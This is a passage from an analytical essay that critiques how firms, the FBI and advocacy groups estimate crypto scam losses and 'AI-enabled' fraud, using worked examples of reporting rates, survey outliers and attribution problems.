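If victims sent V in total and the firm captured a share c of it, the firm's total remains a lower bound as long as it wrongly includes no more than (1 − c)V. For example, if victims sent $100 million, the firm could wrongly include up to $90 million if it captured 10% of that money, but only $10 million if it captured 90%. The lower-bound claim therefore becomes harder to defend as tracing improves, unless the labels improve too.

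Readers also learn very little about a total's accuracy from knowing that it is a lower bound. Gomez and colleagues at first missed some exchange wallets, which made their ransomware total nearly five times too high. If their addresses covered less than about a fifth of all ransom payments, the inflated total would still be a lower bound, because the payments they missed would exceed the overcount.

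There is good reason to doubt that TRM's $158 billion total for illicit activity in 2025 is a floor. It includes $72 billion received by A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble that Russian networks use to avoid sanctions. TRM estimates that about 34% of A7A5's trading volume was probably artificial, with the same coins moving in circles to make the market look busy. If that share applied to the $72 billion, about $24 billion of the total would be circular trading. TRM removes some internal transfers from its totals, but it isn't clear that it removed these. It also says that not all of A7A5's volume is sanctions evasion.

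None of this directly affects the fraud figures. Chainalysis's $14 billion for scams is very probably a lower bound, since TRM's verified total for the same year is $9 billion higher and both firms certainly miss some scams. TRM's $35 billion is a less certain lower bound because it includes unverified complaints.

Lower bounds on the totals for two years also don't give a lower bound on the growth between them, and the same is true of shares. Chainalysis's estimate of the illicit share of all cryptocurrency transactions fell from 0.61% in 2023 to 0.14% in 2024, but the firm expected the 2024 figure to rise as it found more addresses.

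### Estimating the unseen part

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and release them. If they later catch another 100 and 20 are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds around 500. In general, the estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the overlap. Analysts could do the same with two lists of scam addresses, since addresses are easy to match exactly.

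The method depends on the two lists being independent, so that being on one doesn't make an address more likely to be on the other. The lists in the DeadBolt data weren't independent. Of the payment addresses that had received money, Shodan found 64 and Censys found 49, all of which Shodan also had. The method therefore estimates a total of 64 × 49 ÷ 49, or 64, which leaves no missed addresses, although the two scanners had missed more than 2,400.

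Both scanners missed the same kind of victim because they could detect only devices that still displayed a ransom note when data collection began, almost a year after the first attacks. Victims who paid and recovered their files had no reason to leave the note in place, so those who mattered most for a revenue estimate were the hardest to detect.

The Dutch police had keys for 155 addresses, of which the scanners had found 30. Combining the police list with the scanners' 4,997 addresses gives an estimate of about 25,800 payment addresses, paid or unpaid. The scanners' data alone give an estimate of about 5,000, which is too low because the researchers eventually found more than 7,400. The larger estimate may be too high, since victims who got a key from the police could have cleaned their devices before the scans, but it still shows that the scanners missed most victims.

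Complaint databases have the same weakness as the scanners. A victim who reports an address to Chainabuse is probably more likely than average to report it to the police, and someone too embarrassed to tell anybody appears on neither list. Capture–recapture on two complaint databases would therefore underestimate the total, perhaps by a lot. Comparing complaints with records seized from scam compounds would be better, although police tend to raid compounds they already know about.

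Exchanges could provide a more useful second list, because they see withdrawals whether or not the customer ever complains. The customer survey that would test a firm's labels could also measure its coverage directly, whereas the firms' revisions give only indirect evidence of it. The exchange would need to sample from all withdrawals, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If the survey confirmed 100 scam payments and a tracing firm had already labelled the recipients of 30, the firm's coverage of scam money from that exchange would be about 30%, give or take 9 points. The sample would have to be large, because most withdrawals are not scam payments, and the survey would miss victims who still believe their investment is real.

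## Comparing traced totals with complaints and surveys

Complaints and surveys are two other ways to measure fraud. A complaint total adds up the losses victims report to an authority such as the FBI. A survey asks a sample of people what they lost and scales the answers up to the population. Both start with victims instead of blockchain addresses, so they can include money that never moved on a blockchain. Complaint totals miss victims who don't report their losses. Surveys can reach some of these victims, but the results depend on respondents' memory and honesty.

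Neither complaints nor surveys count victims who don't yet know they are victims, and there may be many. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were paying into fake crypto investments, and 78% of them hadn't realised.

### What the FBI counts as a crypto loss

The FBI received 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency for 2025, with losses of about $11.4 billion, 22% more than the year before. About $7.2 billion of this was crypto investment fraud, which would include most romance baiting. Fake technical support accounted for another $1.2 billion.

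The FBI includes a complaint in its crypto total if it "contains some reference to virtual currency". If the teacher had wired $60,000 to a bank account to buy coins that didn't exist, the FBI would count the loss, but no tracing firm could see it. The FBI's table for Alabama gives some indication of how common this is. It splits the state's $93.8 million of crypto losses into $59.5 million tagged "Cryptocurrency Wallet" and $34.3 million tagged "Cryptocurrency". The table doesn't define the tags, but the first presumably marks cases where the victim identified a wallet.

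FBI analysts adjust some of the reported losses, but a few victims probably still report the balance shown on the fake site instead of what they paid in. Complaints about recovery scams, in which someone offers to get a victim's money back for a fee, add $1.4 billion to the total. The FBI warns that this figure may include losses from the original scam. Complaints from people outside the United States account for almost $1.6 billion of the $20.9 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime.

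### A US figure beside a world total

Chainalysis's $14 billion figure for 2025 covers the whole world. If it measured the same thing as the FBI's $11.4 billion, people who complained to one American agency would account for 81% of the money crypto scams took in worldwide. Either the FBI's figure includes a lot that Chainalysis wouldn't count, or Chainalysis is missing a lot. To test the first explanation, the table excludes everything doubtful from the FBI's figure.

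| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| All complaints that mention cryptocurrency | $11.4 billion |
| Drop data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps, which are mostly hacking | $10.3 billion |
| Drop every recovery-scam loss | $8.9 billion |
| Drop 8%, the foreign share of losses from all internet crime | $8.2 billion |
| Keep only 63%, the share with a wallet tag in Alabama | $5.2 billion |

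These deductions are deliberately large, and one state is weak evidence for the last of them. The remaining $5.2 billion is still 37% of Chainalysis's total. If Americans reported half of the money they lost this way, they lost $10.4 billion, and victims in all other countries would account for only $3.6 billion of the total.

More likely, Chainalysis's total is incomplete. Suppose Americans reported 50% of their losses and bore 40% of the world's losses. The world total would then be $26 billion, and Chainalysis would have found 54% of it. Without the Alabama deduction, the world total would be $41 billion and Chainalysis would have found 34%. The 50% and 40% are guesses, but the $14 billion would be complete only at extreme values, such as Americans reporting 60% of their losses and bearing 62% of the world's. The years also don't match exactly, since the FBI presumably counts a loss when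 the victim complains, which may be months after the payment.

The FBI's figures also help estimate how fast scams are growing. Chainalysis's first estimates rose 41% between 2024 and 2025, but its detection may have improved as well. Over the same period, the FBI's crypto losses rose 22%. If scam losses worldwide grew at that rate too, the share Chainalysis detected must have risen by about 16%. Complaint trends can also mislead, because people's willingness to report can change. Complaints about crypto investment fraud rose 48% but losses only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell. Perhaps scammers went after smaller sums, or more people with smaller losses came forward.

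### Where the 85% comes from

Commentators often add that 85% of fraud victims never report. Marrinan attributes this to "academic research" without naming any, and uses it to raise the FBI's figure for 2024 from $16.6 billion to a possible $110 billion in crypto scam losses. But the $16.6 billion covered all internet crime. The crypto part was about $9.3 billion, which the same arithmetic would raise to $62 billion. Marrinan also puts the FBI's figure 67% above Chainalysis's first estimate of $9.9 billion for that year, but the crypto part was slightly below that estimate.

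TRM Labs uses the same rate. Its own estimate, given in *TRM's Ari Redbord Testifies Before House Committee on Homeland Security*, is that "only about 15% of victims come forward".

The oldest version of this reporting rate seems to come from a US survey described in *Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995). According to a summary, *Fraud Victimization*, researchers interviewed 1,246 people, and victims had reported only 15% of the frauds to the authorities. The frauds most likely to succeed included car repairs, fake warranties and "900" phone numbers. No firm evidence links this survey to the modern claim, which may equally come from newer surveys with similar results. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) cites a survey for England and Wales that found 15%, and the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found 14% in 2017.

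Surveys do not support Marrinan's wording that 85% of victims never report "to anyone". According to Police and Security News' summary of the Bureau's results, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021), only 14% of victims went to the police, but 42% contacted a company's customer service department, 31% told their bank or another payment provider, and 77% told family or friends. In a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 82% of American victims said they had told a payment provider, and about 10% had told the police. Banks and exchanges therefore hear about far more fraud than the FBI does.

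### Two ways to apply 85% to $35 billion

TRM's publications contain two very different corrections for victims who don't report fraud. The House testimony starts from $35 billion in payments to fraud and concludes that worldwide losses to cyber-enabled fraud "likely exceed" $200 billion. If 15% of victims report, the true total is 6.7 times the reported one. According to TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, last updated in April 2026, harm in some categories could be "as much as 85% beyond observable datasets", a factor of 1.85.

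| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only 15% of victims report | $35 billion ÷ 0.15 | $233 billion |
| Harm is 85% above what TRM observes | $35 billion × 1.85 | $65 billion |

The April article also puts scam volume at $30 billion instead of $35 billion. TRM may have arrived at its headline figure of $200 billion by dividing $30 billion by 0.15.

Dividing by a 15% reporting rate makes sense for a complaint total but not for a traced one. Suppose 100 victims each send $1,000 to the same address and 15 of them complain. The complaints add up to $15,000, and dividing by 0.15 correctly gives $100,000. Tracing the address gives the full $100,000, because the ledger also records payments from victims who did not complain. Dividing that by 0.15 gives about $667,000, nearly seven times the actual loss.

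A tracing firm can miss an address if none of the victims who paid it report it. If each victim has a 15% chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* victims reports is 1 − 0.85ⁿ. This is 15% for an address with one victim, 56% for five and 96% for twenty. A scam that reuses its addresses is therefore likely to be detected, while one that gives every victim a new address can stay almost as hidden from tracing as it is from the police, unless the analyst can connect the addresses. Dividing a traced total by its coverage, the share of all fraud payments it includes, corrects for the missing payments, but coverage can't be worked out from the share of victims who report.

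The objection applies to TRM's figure even though about $12 billion of it comes from complaints on Chainabuse, because TRM appears to count everything that reached the reported addresses. If the $12 billion covered only the complainants' own losses, dividing that part by 0.15 would be fair, but the total would be $103 billion instead of $233 billion. The House testimony also describes the $35 billion as "confirmed" flows, although TRM elsewhere calls the Chainabuse part "alleged".

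### The Consumer Federation's $80.7 billion

The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, rightly applies the correction for underreporting to complaints. Its July 2026 update uses the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 14% reporting rate, which implies that true losses are 7.1 times reported losses. This factor raises the FBI's figure for 2025 crypto losses from $11.4 billion to $80.7 billion, and its figure for AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

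The $80.7 billion estimate is right only if about 1.1 million people lost money in 2025 without telling the FBI, and lost $62,604 on average, the same as people who complained. An equal average is hard to accept, because someone who loses their retirement savings has much more reason to contact the FBI than someone who loses $200.

Suppose 900 victims lose $1,000 each and 100 lose $100,000 each. If 10% of the first group and half of the second report, 140 of the 1,000 victims report, or 14%. But they report $5.1 million of the $10.9 million lost, or 47%. Multiplying the reported losses by 7.1, the inverse of 14%, gives about $36 million, more than three times the actual total.

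The Federation acknowledges that 14% is a share of incidents and that people with larger losses may report more often, but it uses the rate because no national estimate of the dollar share exists. The Bureau's survey gives a strong reason to worry about this choice. Its victims lost $1,090 on average, and the Federation applies their reporting rate to people who lost nearly sixty times as much. The survey also put total losses at just over $3.2 billion in 2017, while the Federation's method gives $119 billion for 2024. For both totals to be right, the survey's restriction to personal fraud and the large growth in losses since 2017 would have to explain a 37-fold gap.

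The Federation's claim that its $80.7 billion estimate is a floor is too strong. The Federation cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of Americans who had lost money to an online scam said they contacted law enforcement. Using that rate would lower the estimate to about $44 billion.

Its best supporting evidence comes from Australia, where the consumer regulator compared complaints to its Scamwatch service with national surveys and losses recorded by banks and payment platforms. It found that Scamwatch captured less than 13% of the money lost. This figure measures dollars, so it avoids the problem in the example above. But it describes a different complaint service in a different country, and the share reaching the FBI could be much higher or lower. US estimates are very uncertain. From $2.4 billion in reported losses, the Federal Trade Commission estimates that Americans over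 60 lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024.

### When one answer drives a survey

Surveys that ask a sample of people how much they lost do not depend on the reporting rate. The classic objection, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made about cybercrime surveys, is that a few large answers can account for most of the total.

The United States has about 267 million adults, so in a survey of 2,500 each respondent represents about 107,000 people. If one of them reports a loss of $500,000, that answer alone adds $53 billion to the national estimate. The person may have misremembered, typed an extra zero or included fake profits shown on a scam site, and the researchers usually can't check.

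Surveys underestimate fraud losses more often than they overestimate them. The FBI received complaints from 18,589 people who each lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency, or about one in every 14,000 American adults. If there were no other such victims, a survey of 2,500 people would have roughly a one-in-six chance of including at least one of them. Most surveys of that size would therefore miss the largest losses and underestimate the total, while a few would include one and greatly overestimate it.

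Later surveys have reduced the effect of single large losses in two ways. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used a much larger sample of 51,200 adults. One $500,000 loss in that sample would add about $2.6 billion at today's population, which is far less than in a smaller survey but still most of the $3.2 billion the survey found. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance surveyed only 2,500 people but capped extreme losses, and estimated US scam losses at $64.8 billion. The Federation's comparable figure for 2024, based on complaints, is $97.9 billion, and the Federation attributes the difference to the cap.

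Capping limits the effect of a false answer, but it also cuts real losses, and very large losses are a big part of the harm in romance baiting. The total also depends on where the researchers choose to set the cap.

Some victims also don't admit they were defrauded. A review by the Stanford Center on Longevity, cited by the Federation, found error rates as high as 78% in survey participants' answers about being victims. The center's *The Scope of the Problem* (2016) reports that estimates of how many people experience fraud vary widely.

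Surveys are more dependable for questions where each person counts equally, such as whether a victim told the police. A survey that asked victims how much they lost and whom they told could produce separate reporting rates for small, medium and large losses. The Federation could then replace its single factor of 7.1 with one for each loss size. The survey would need enough people with large losses, perhaps recruited through banks and exchanges.

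### What agreement between methods would show

The Federation argues that its total is credible because other methods give similar results. One of its examples is a consumer survey by IPX1031, a financial services company, which found that 30% of adults had been scam victims in the past year and lost $1,600 on average. That comes to $128 billion, close to the Federation's $119 billion for 2024.

The two estimates have similar totals but describe very different crimes. The survey implies 80 million victims who lost $1,600 each. The Federation's method implies about 1.8 million victims who lost $65,000 each, because 256,256 people reported a loss to the FBI that year and the Federation assumes they were 14% of all victims. If one estimate is right about the victims, the other is wrong, and the similarity of their totals is a coincidence.

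Complaint totals can also agree because they come from the same people. The FBI recorded $8.6 billion in investment fraud for 2025, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that the Federal Trade Commission recorded $7.9 billion. Some victims probably complained to both agencies, so the second figure is not fully independent support for the first.

Traced totals depend partly on complaints, because tracing firms take some of their addresses from victims' reports. Suppose 100 scams each take $1 million and victims complain about only 30 of them. A tracing firm that works from those complaints finds $30 million. Its list matches the complaints almost perfectly, although it has missed 70% of the money. Publicity that brought more victims forward would also raise both totals.

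Shared sources make agreement between the totals weak evidence, but they make disagreement more informative. When the FBI passes a victim's complaint to a tracing firm's investigators, the firm can add every payment that reached the same address, so its total should be well above the complainants' own losses. For 2025, Chainalysis's world total is only 23% above the FBI's mostly American one. This is partly because the FBI counts money that never reached a scam address, but even after the harsh deductions above, the FBI's total is too large for complete coverage by Chainalysis to be plausible.

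## What makes a fraud AI-enabled

The totals discussed so far include scams whether or not they involved AI. A victim's payment doesn't show whether the scammer used AI, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as victims' descriptions, scam websites and videos, seized records, or scammers' payments to AI vendors.

People use "AI fraud" to mean at least three different things:

- **AI-enabled fraud** is fraud in which the scammer used AI at some stage, whether or not it changed the outcome.
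- **AI-branded fraud** offers AI as the bait, such as a trading bot that supposedly makes its owner rich.
- **AI-attributable loss** is the part of the loss that would not have occurred if the scammer had had no AI tools.

### Four cases

TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud* describes scammers who were probably using a language model to write to people in both Chinese and English. Suppose a scam compound takes $10 million a year from English speakers, then replaces its translators with a chatbot and takes $10 million again the next year. All of the second $10 million is AI-enabled, but none of it is AI-attributable, although the scammers' profit has gone up. If the chatbot also lets them take $2 million from German speakers that year, the AI-enabled total is $12 million and the AI-attributable loss is $2 million.

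A site might sell an "AI trading bot" while a person makes up the profits and types them in. This fraud is AI-branded but uses no AI. Most of the loss would probably have happened anyway, because the operator could have offered currency trading if AI were less fashionable. Excitement about AI may have brought in some extra victims, but restricting criminals' access to AI tools wouldn't have protected them.

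Celebrity deepfakes are harder to classify. In the older form of the double-your-bitcoin scam, scammers hijacked popular YouTube channels and streamed real interviews with people like Elon Musk, with a scam website overlaid. Since at least mid-2024 they have used deepfakes in which the celebrity seems to endorse the site. TRM traced an address that a victim of a Musk deepfake reported in June 2024, and found that several people had apparently paid it within about 20 minutes, probably while the stream was live. The timing is good evidence that the stream brought in the money, but it doesn't show that the stream needed a deepfake. The older version also made money, since the academic estimate of $12.2 million for giveaway scams covers payments up to April 2023.

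The scammers behind that address received at least $5 million between March 2024 and January 2025, but TRM doesn't say how much of it came from deepfake streams. The type of scam is also uncertain. TRM's article calls it a giveaway, while Redbord (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Ari Redbord* that the deepfake Musk was promoting an AI-driven trading platform. The article links the trading-platform story to a different report, from November 2023, of a scam that was both AI-enabled and AI-branded and whose scammers probably received over $3.3 million.

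The strongest case for AI-attributable loss is the fraud against Arup, a London-based engineering firm. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message in January 2024, apparently from the chief financial officer (CFO), asking for a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the scammers had faked everyone else on the call using public video and audio. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25.6 million to five bank accounts over a week.

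Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, so the message alone was probably not enough. The call best explains the change of mind. A good phone impression of the CFO might still have worked, since criminals were tricking companies into wiring money long before they had deepfakes.

| Case | Scammer used AI? | Scam advertised AI? | Loss without AI? | Victim's payment on a ledger? |
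|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot translation | Yes | No | Much the same, at a higher cost | Yes |
| Hand-run "AI trading bot" | No | Yes | Probably much the same | Yes |
| Celebrity deepfake | Yes | Sometimes | Probably smaller | Yes |
| Arup | Yes | No | Probably none | No |

The Arup fraud is the one case that probably would have failed without AI, but on-chain tracing would put Arup's loss at zero because its payments are not on the blockchain.

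The AI label also does not show how much AI contributed to a fraud. TRM found that MetaMax, one of the largest pyramid schemes of 2024, took in close to $200 million and appeared to have an AI-generated chief executive. An analyst who labels the scheme AI-enabled adds the whole amount to the total for AI-enabled fraud, even if most investors joined because a friend had been paid.

### How a complaint gets the FBI's AI tag

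The FBI first included an "AI Related" tag in its annual report for 2025, counting 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. A complaint qualifies if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which doesn't require evidence that the scammer used AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime and an adjusted loss.

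If the teacher from Ohio writes in the complaint that the scammer's face flickered on a video call, or that the site promised AI trading, the FBI can apply the tag and add the full $60,000 to the AI total. It could even do so if the teacher only mentions asking ChatGPT whether the site was genuine. But the FBI also says that its tags relate to the "medium or tool used to facilitate crime", and an analyst who followed that wording would leave out the ChatGPT complaint. The report doesn't explain which reading the analysts used.

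Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The tag is much rarer in other types of fraud where one might expect to find AI. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise, the type of fraud that hit Arup, have the tag. Their losses total $30 million, which is 1% of all reported losses to business email compromise and not much more than Arup alone lost. In romance scams, the tag covers 2% of losses.

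Most of the tagged losses involved cryptocurrency, though the FBI gives two figures for the crypto losses, $659 million and $742 million. The smaller one comes from a breakdown by type of crime. Each complaint has exactly one type, so the breakdown should add up to the headline totals, but it comes to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The FBI doesn't explain the gap, which may come from using different versions of the data. The crypto share is about 83% in both sets of figures. The FBI's crypto tag also requires only a reference, so the $742 million is the loss in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency.

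News reports have treated the references to AI as firmer evidence of its use. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes the $893 million as losses to AI-related scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud. The FBI encourages this by describing losses to scams "involving AI" in the same chapter.

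### Missed AI and imagined AI

The tag can miss frauds that used AI and include frauds that didn't. A victim may chat with a language model for weeks without realizing it, and so never mention AI. Another may mistake a bad video connection or stolen photographs for AI-generated content.

The FBI emphasises the first error. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the other cases.

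The two errors can be put into one formula. Let *u* be the share of scams that used AI, *d* the share of their victims who mention it, and *f* the share of other victims who mention AI anyway, because they guessed wrongly, saw an AI-branded pitch or consulted a chatbot. The share of complaints that mention AI is then *u* × *d* + (1 − *u*) × *f*. For investment fraud in 2025 it was about 6%, or 4,356 complaints out of 72,984. That 6% is compatible with very different values of *u*:

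| Victims of AI scams who mention AI (*d*) | Other victims who mention AI (*f*) | Scams that used AI (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 3% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 6% | 0% |

Nobody has measured *d* or *f*, so we can't tell from the FBI's count how common AI is in investment fraud. AI-enabled losses could be higher or lower than the $893 million, although I'd guess they are higher, since fluent text is so hard to recognise as AI. The Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion corrects for victims who don't complain, but not for either of these errors.

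The tag also depends on who writes the complaint. People over 60 filed 20% of all complaints to the FBI but only 14% of those with the AI tag. Scammers may use AI less on older people, but older victims may also be less likely to recognise it or mention it. The average loss in AI-tagged investment complaints was about $145,000, against $118,500 for all investment complaints. AI may make scams more lucrative, but people who lose more also have more reason to investigate what happened and write a long complaint, which is more likely to mention AI.

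Professional investigators also have to guess whether a scam used AI. TRM suspected a live deepfake in one romance-baiting video call because of an unnatural-looking hairline, and AI-detection software supported the suspicion. Redbord's testimony gives a figure of at least $60 million for this scam and others linked to it. The evidence of AI comes from one call, so it only weakly supports calling the whole $60 million AI-enabled.

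### TRM's report shares

TRM has better data than the FBI on one of these errors. According to TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (August 2026), references to AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022. The growth is about 13-fold excluding references from victims who used tools like ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already encountered.

TRM says these remaining reports make up about half of the increase. That is true only if nearly all the 2022 references to AI were about scammers' use of it, which is a reasonable assumption because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reports in 2022 mentioned AI, all of them about scammers' use. A 25-fold rise brings the total to 250, and a 13-fold rise brings the scammers' part to 130, so scammers' use accounts for 120 of the 240 added reports, or half. If only 5 of the original 10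 had been about scammers' use, that part would have risen to 65 and accounted for 60 of the 240, or a quarter.

The 13-fold figure still mixes two of the three notions. TRM includes deepfakes and chatbots, but also "AI-branded lures", so a trading bot advertised as AI but run by hand counts in full. TRM doesn't publish the starting share, so a 13-fold rise could mean going from 0.1% of reports to 1.3%, or from 2% to 26%.

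TRM calls even the series showing 13-fold growth a conservative floor, because many victims never notice the AI. Such underreporting makes the count for a given year too low, but it doesn't necessarily make the growth rate too low. If the share of scams using AI rose from 10% to 40%, and the share of their victims who noticed and reported it rose from 1% to 3.25%, AI reports would rise 13-fold, from 0.1% to 1.3% of the total, while actual use rose only fourfold. Victims have heard far more about deepfakes since 2022, so some of the measured growth probably comes from greater awareness.

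TRM's other figures are easy to misread:

- **17% of crypto scams with active websites claim to sell AI products.** This measures AI branding, and says nothing about whether the scammers use AI. It is also a share of scams and not of money. Multiplying it by TRM's $35 billion would give about $6 billion, but TRM itself says the largest scams by value aren't AI-branded.
- **Reported losses to deepfake scams in 2026 already exceed all of 2025 by 263%.** That is about 3.6 times as much, in less than eight months. TRM gives no dollar amounts.
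- **Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026.** TRM warns that this figure rests on a very small base and one outsized report. If victims reported $10,000 in the first quarter, a single $4 million loss in the second would be enough.

The warning about the 400-fold rise probably applies to the 263% figure too, because that figure could include the same outsized report. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) sensibly left out the 400-fold figure but repeated the 263% without a caveat.

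### The adoption index

The 40% in The Block's headline comes from TRM's index, which scores how far criminals have adopted AI on a scale from 0 to 100. TRM puts crypto crime as a whole at 54 for 2026, up from 28 in 2024. It scores scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets separately, each on three components:

1. Prevalence, meaning the share of known activity that shows a link to AI.
2. Lifecycle breadth, meaning how many of five stages (targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cash-out) show any AI use.
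3. Sophistication, from basic AI-generated content up to deepfakes and autonomous systems.

TRM combines these into a weighted score and sorts each type of crime into one of three stages called Horizon, Emerging and Mature. The methodology does not include the weights or the cut-offs between stages.

Only prevalence could be a plain measurement, and for scams it is subject to the reporting problems above. Scoring sophistication requires someone to decide how much more advanced a deepfake is than a chatbot. Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, it uses "a considered expert assessment", and its specialists review all the scores. TRM doesn't say which scores were measured. I think judgement accounts for most of the index, though outsiders can't calculate the share.

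Breadth can also rise a lot when criminals' behaviour hardly changes. If TRM had evidence of AI in two of the five stages and then found one gang using it in a third, breadth would go up by half. TRM scores each year from dated evidence, so the score will tend to rise as researchers publish more about criminals' use of AI. A 40% increase in the index is therefore hard to interpret, and it doesn't mean that 40% more crime involves AI.

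The definitions of the stages also seem to have changed. In July 2025 Redbord defined Mature as the phase in which "AI dominates criminal activity", and said no type of crime had fully reached it. TRM now defines Mature as "embedded and scaled" and puts scams in that phase. Under the older definition, scams would probably be Emerging, the phase in which people work alongside AI tools, because TRM also writes that scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce.

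The index reasonably summarizes what TRM's specialists think, and their ranking of scams first and drug markets last is believable, but the index can't be converted into dollars.

### The 500% rise

In an article last updated in April 2026, TRM Labs reported "a roughly 500% increase in AI-enabled scam activity" over the past year. That is about a sixfold rise, but TRM doesn't define "activity", which could mean victims' reports, separate scams, addresses or dollars. The article gives no starting number or method.

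The 500% most likely measures a rise in reports. Redbord also gave Congress an earlier TRM figure, a 456% rise in reports of generative-AI scams on Chainabuse, the firm's complaint site, between May 2024 and April 2025. Reports had risen 78% the year before, so they grew nearly tenfold in two years. The 500% may be an update of this count, or possibly the 456% rounded up.

A count of reports has all the problems of a share of reports, and it also rises whenever Chainabuse becomes better known. The 13-fold figure avoids the second problem because it is a share of all scam reports. TRM explains in its August publication that dollar growth is hard to attribute to AI, so it relies on reports "rather than a single headline percentage". That policy is sound, but the 500% figure is inconsistent with it.

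Because AI-enabled fraud has no agreed unit of measurement, others have been able to choose their own. Quinn's *AI Fraud Surges 500% as Criminals Supercharge Operations* pairs the 500% with "more than $150 billion lost", which is close to TRM's total for all illicit cryptocurrency activity, including sanctions evasion. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes Chainalysis's entire $14 billion total for crypto scams to impersonation scams that used AI. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated.

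### When nearly every scam uses AI

As AI spreads, the AI-enabled label will cover more and more ordinary fraud. Suppose scammers take $14 billion every year, and the share going to operations that use AI at any stage rises from 10% to 95%. AI-enabled fraud then grows by 850%, from $1.4 billion to $13.3 billion, even though victims lose the same amount each year.

AI use may already be close to standard in some kinds of fraud. TRM cites KnowBe4, a security company, which found some use of AI in at least 73.8% of the phishing emails it analysed from 2024. The same thing has already happened with the FBI's category of "cyber-enabled fraud", in which criminals use the internet or other technology. It made up 85% of all reported losses in 2025, or $17.7 billion, but that figure would not be a sensible estimate of how much the internet added to crime.

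Universal adoption also makes AI-attributable loss harder to estimate, because the obvious method is to compare scams that use AI with similar ones that don't. When only a few scammers work without AI, they are likely to be unusual in other ways, such as being smaller or less competent, so the comparison will overstate AI's effect. The best time to collect this data is while many scammers still don't use AI.

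Narrower labels would be more reliable. The FBI reports just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may use a cloned voice. For a specific technique such as voice cloning, an analyst can ask what the scammer would have done without it and how much that would have cost. Video calls are a good candidate for this analysis because TRM found women in Cambodia advertising themselves on Telegram as "real face models" for scammers who need a person on camera. If hiring one of these women costs little more than a face-swapping tool, taking the tool away would prevent few losses.

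## Payments to AI vendors and what they show

Some scammers pay for AI tools in cryptocurrency, and those payments are the only on-chain evidence of AI use. Other ways of labelling a scam as AI-enabled depend on what a victim noticed or an investigator suspected. Chainalysis found that scams with payment links to AI vendors take in 4.5 times as much money as scams without them. But large scams buy more of everything, so a gap of that size could exist even if the tools did not increase revenue.

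### The 4.5-fold gap

Chainalysis starts with the wallets of Chinese-language vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. It marks the scams with an on-chain link to one of those wallets and compares them with the rest. Burns Koven gave the Senate committee these results for 2025:

| Measure | Scams linked to an AI vendor | Other scams | Ratio |
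|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The numbers fit the first claim better. Linked scams had about nine times the daily revenue of other scams from about nine times as many transfers, or roughly $138 per transfer for linked scams and $133 for others. These figures divide a median by an average, so they aren't true averages, but they don't show that victims of linked scams paid more each time. A more persuasive scam might win over more people instead of getting larger payments, but contacting more people would also increase the number of transfers, so a transfer count can't separate the two effects.

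Chainalysis also sorted scams by daily revenue and daily transfers, and found that 76% of those linked to AI vendors were high on both. If the cutoffs for "high" are the medians, at most half of all scams can be high on both, so the linked scams are unusually large as a group.

Burns Koven refers to "demonstrable on-chain links" without defining them. A link could mean one direct payment, a series of payments, or money that reached the vendor through someone else. We also can't work out AI buyers' share of all scam revenue from the averages alone, because it depends on how many buyers there were. Scams with a link would have taken about 4% of the money if they made up 1% of all scams, and about a third if they made up 10%.

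Chainalysis compared different operations, which may have differed in size before any of them bought anything from AI vendors, so the gap may not be due to AI. The press has still treated it as the effect of AI, and The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes it as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

### Larger operations buy more of everything

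Two other comparisons in the same analysis make the causal reading hard to believe. Scams linked to phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, were 688 times as effective "in dollar terms" as regular scams, which presumably means they took 688 times as much money. Scams whose operators bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. The average payment was four times as large for the first group and twice as large for the second, so most of the difference comes from the number of payments, which was about 172 times as high for the first group and 119 times as high for the second.

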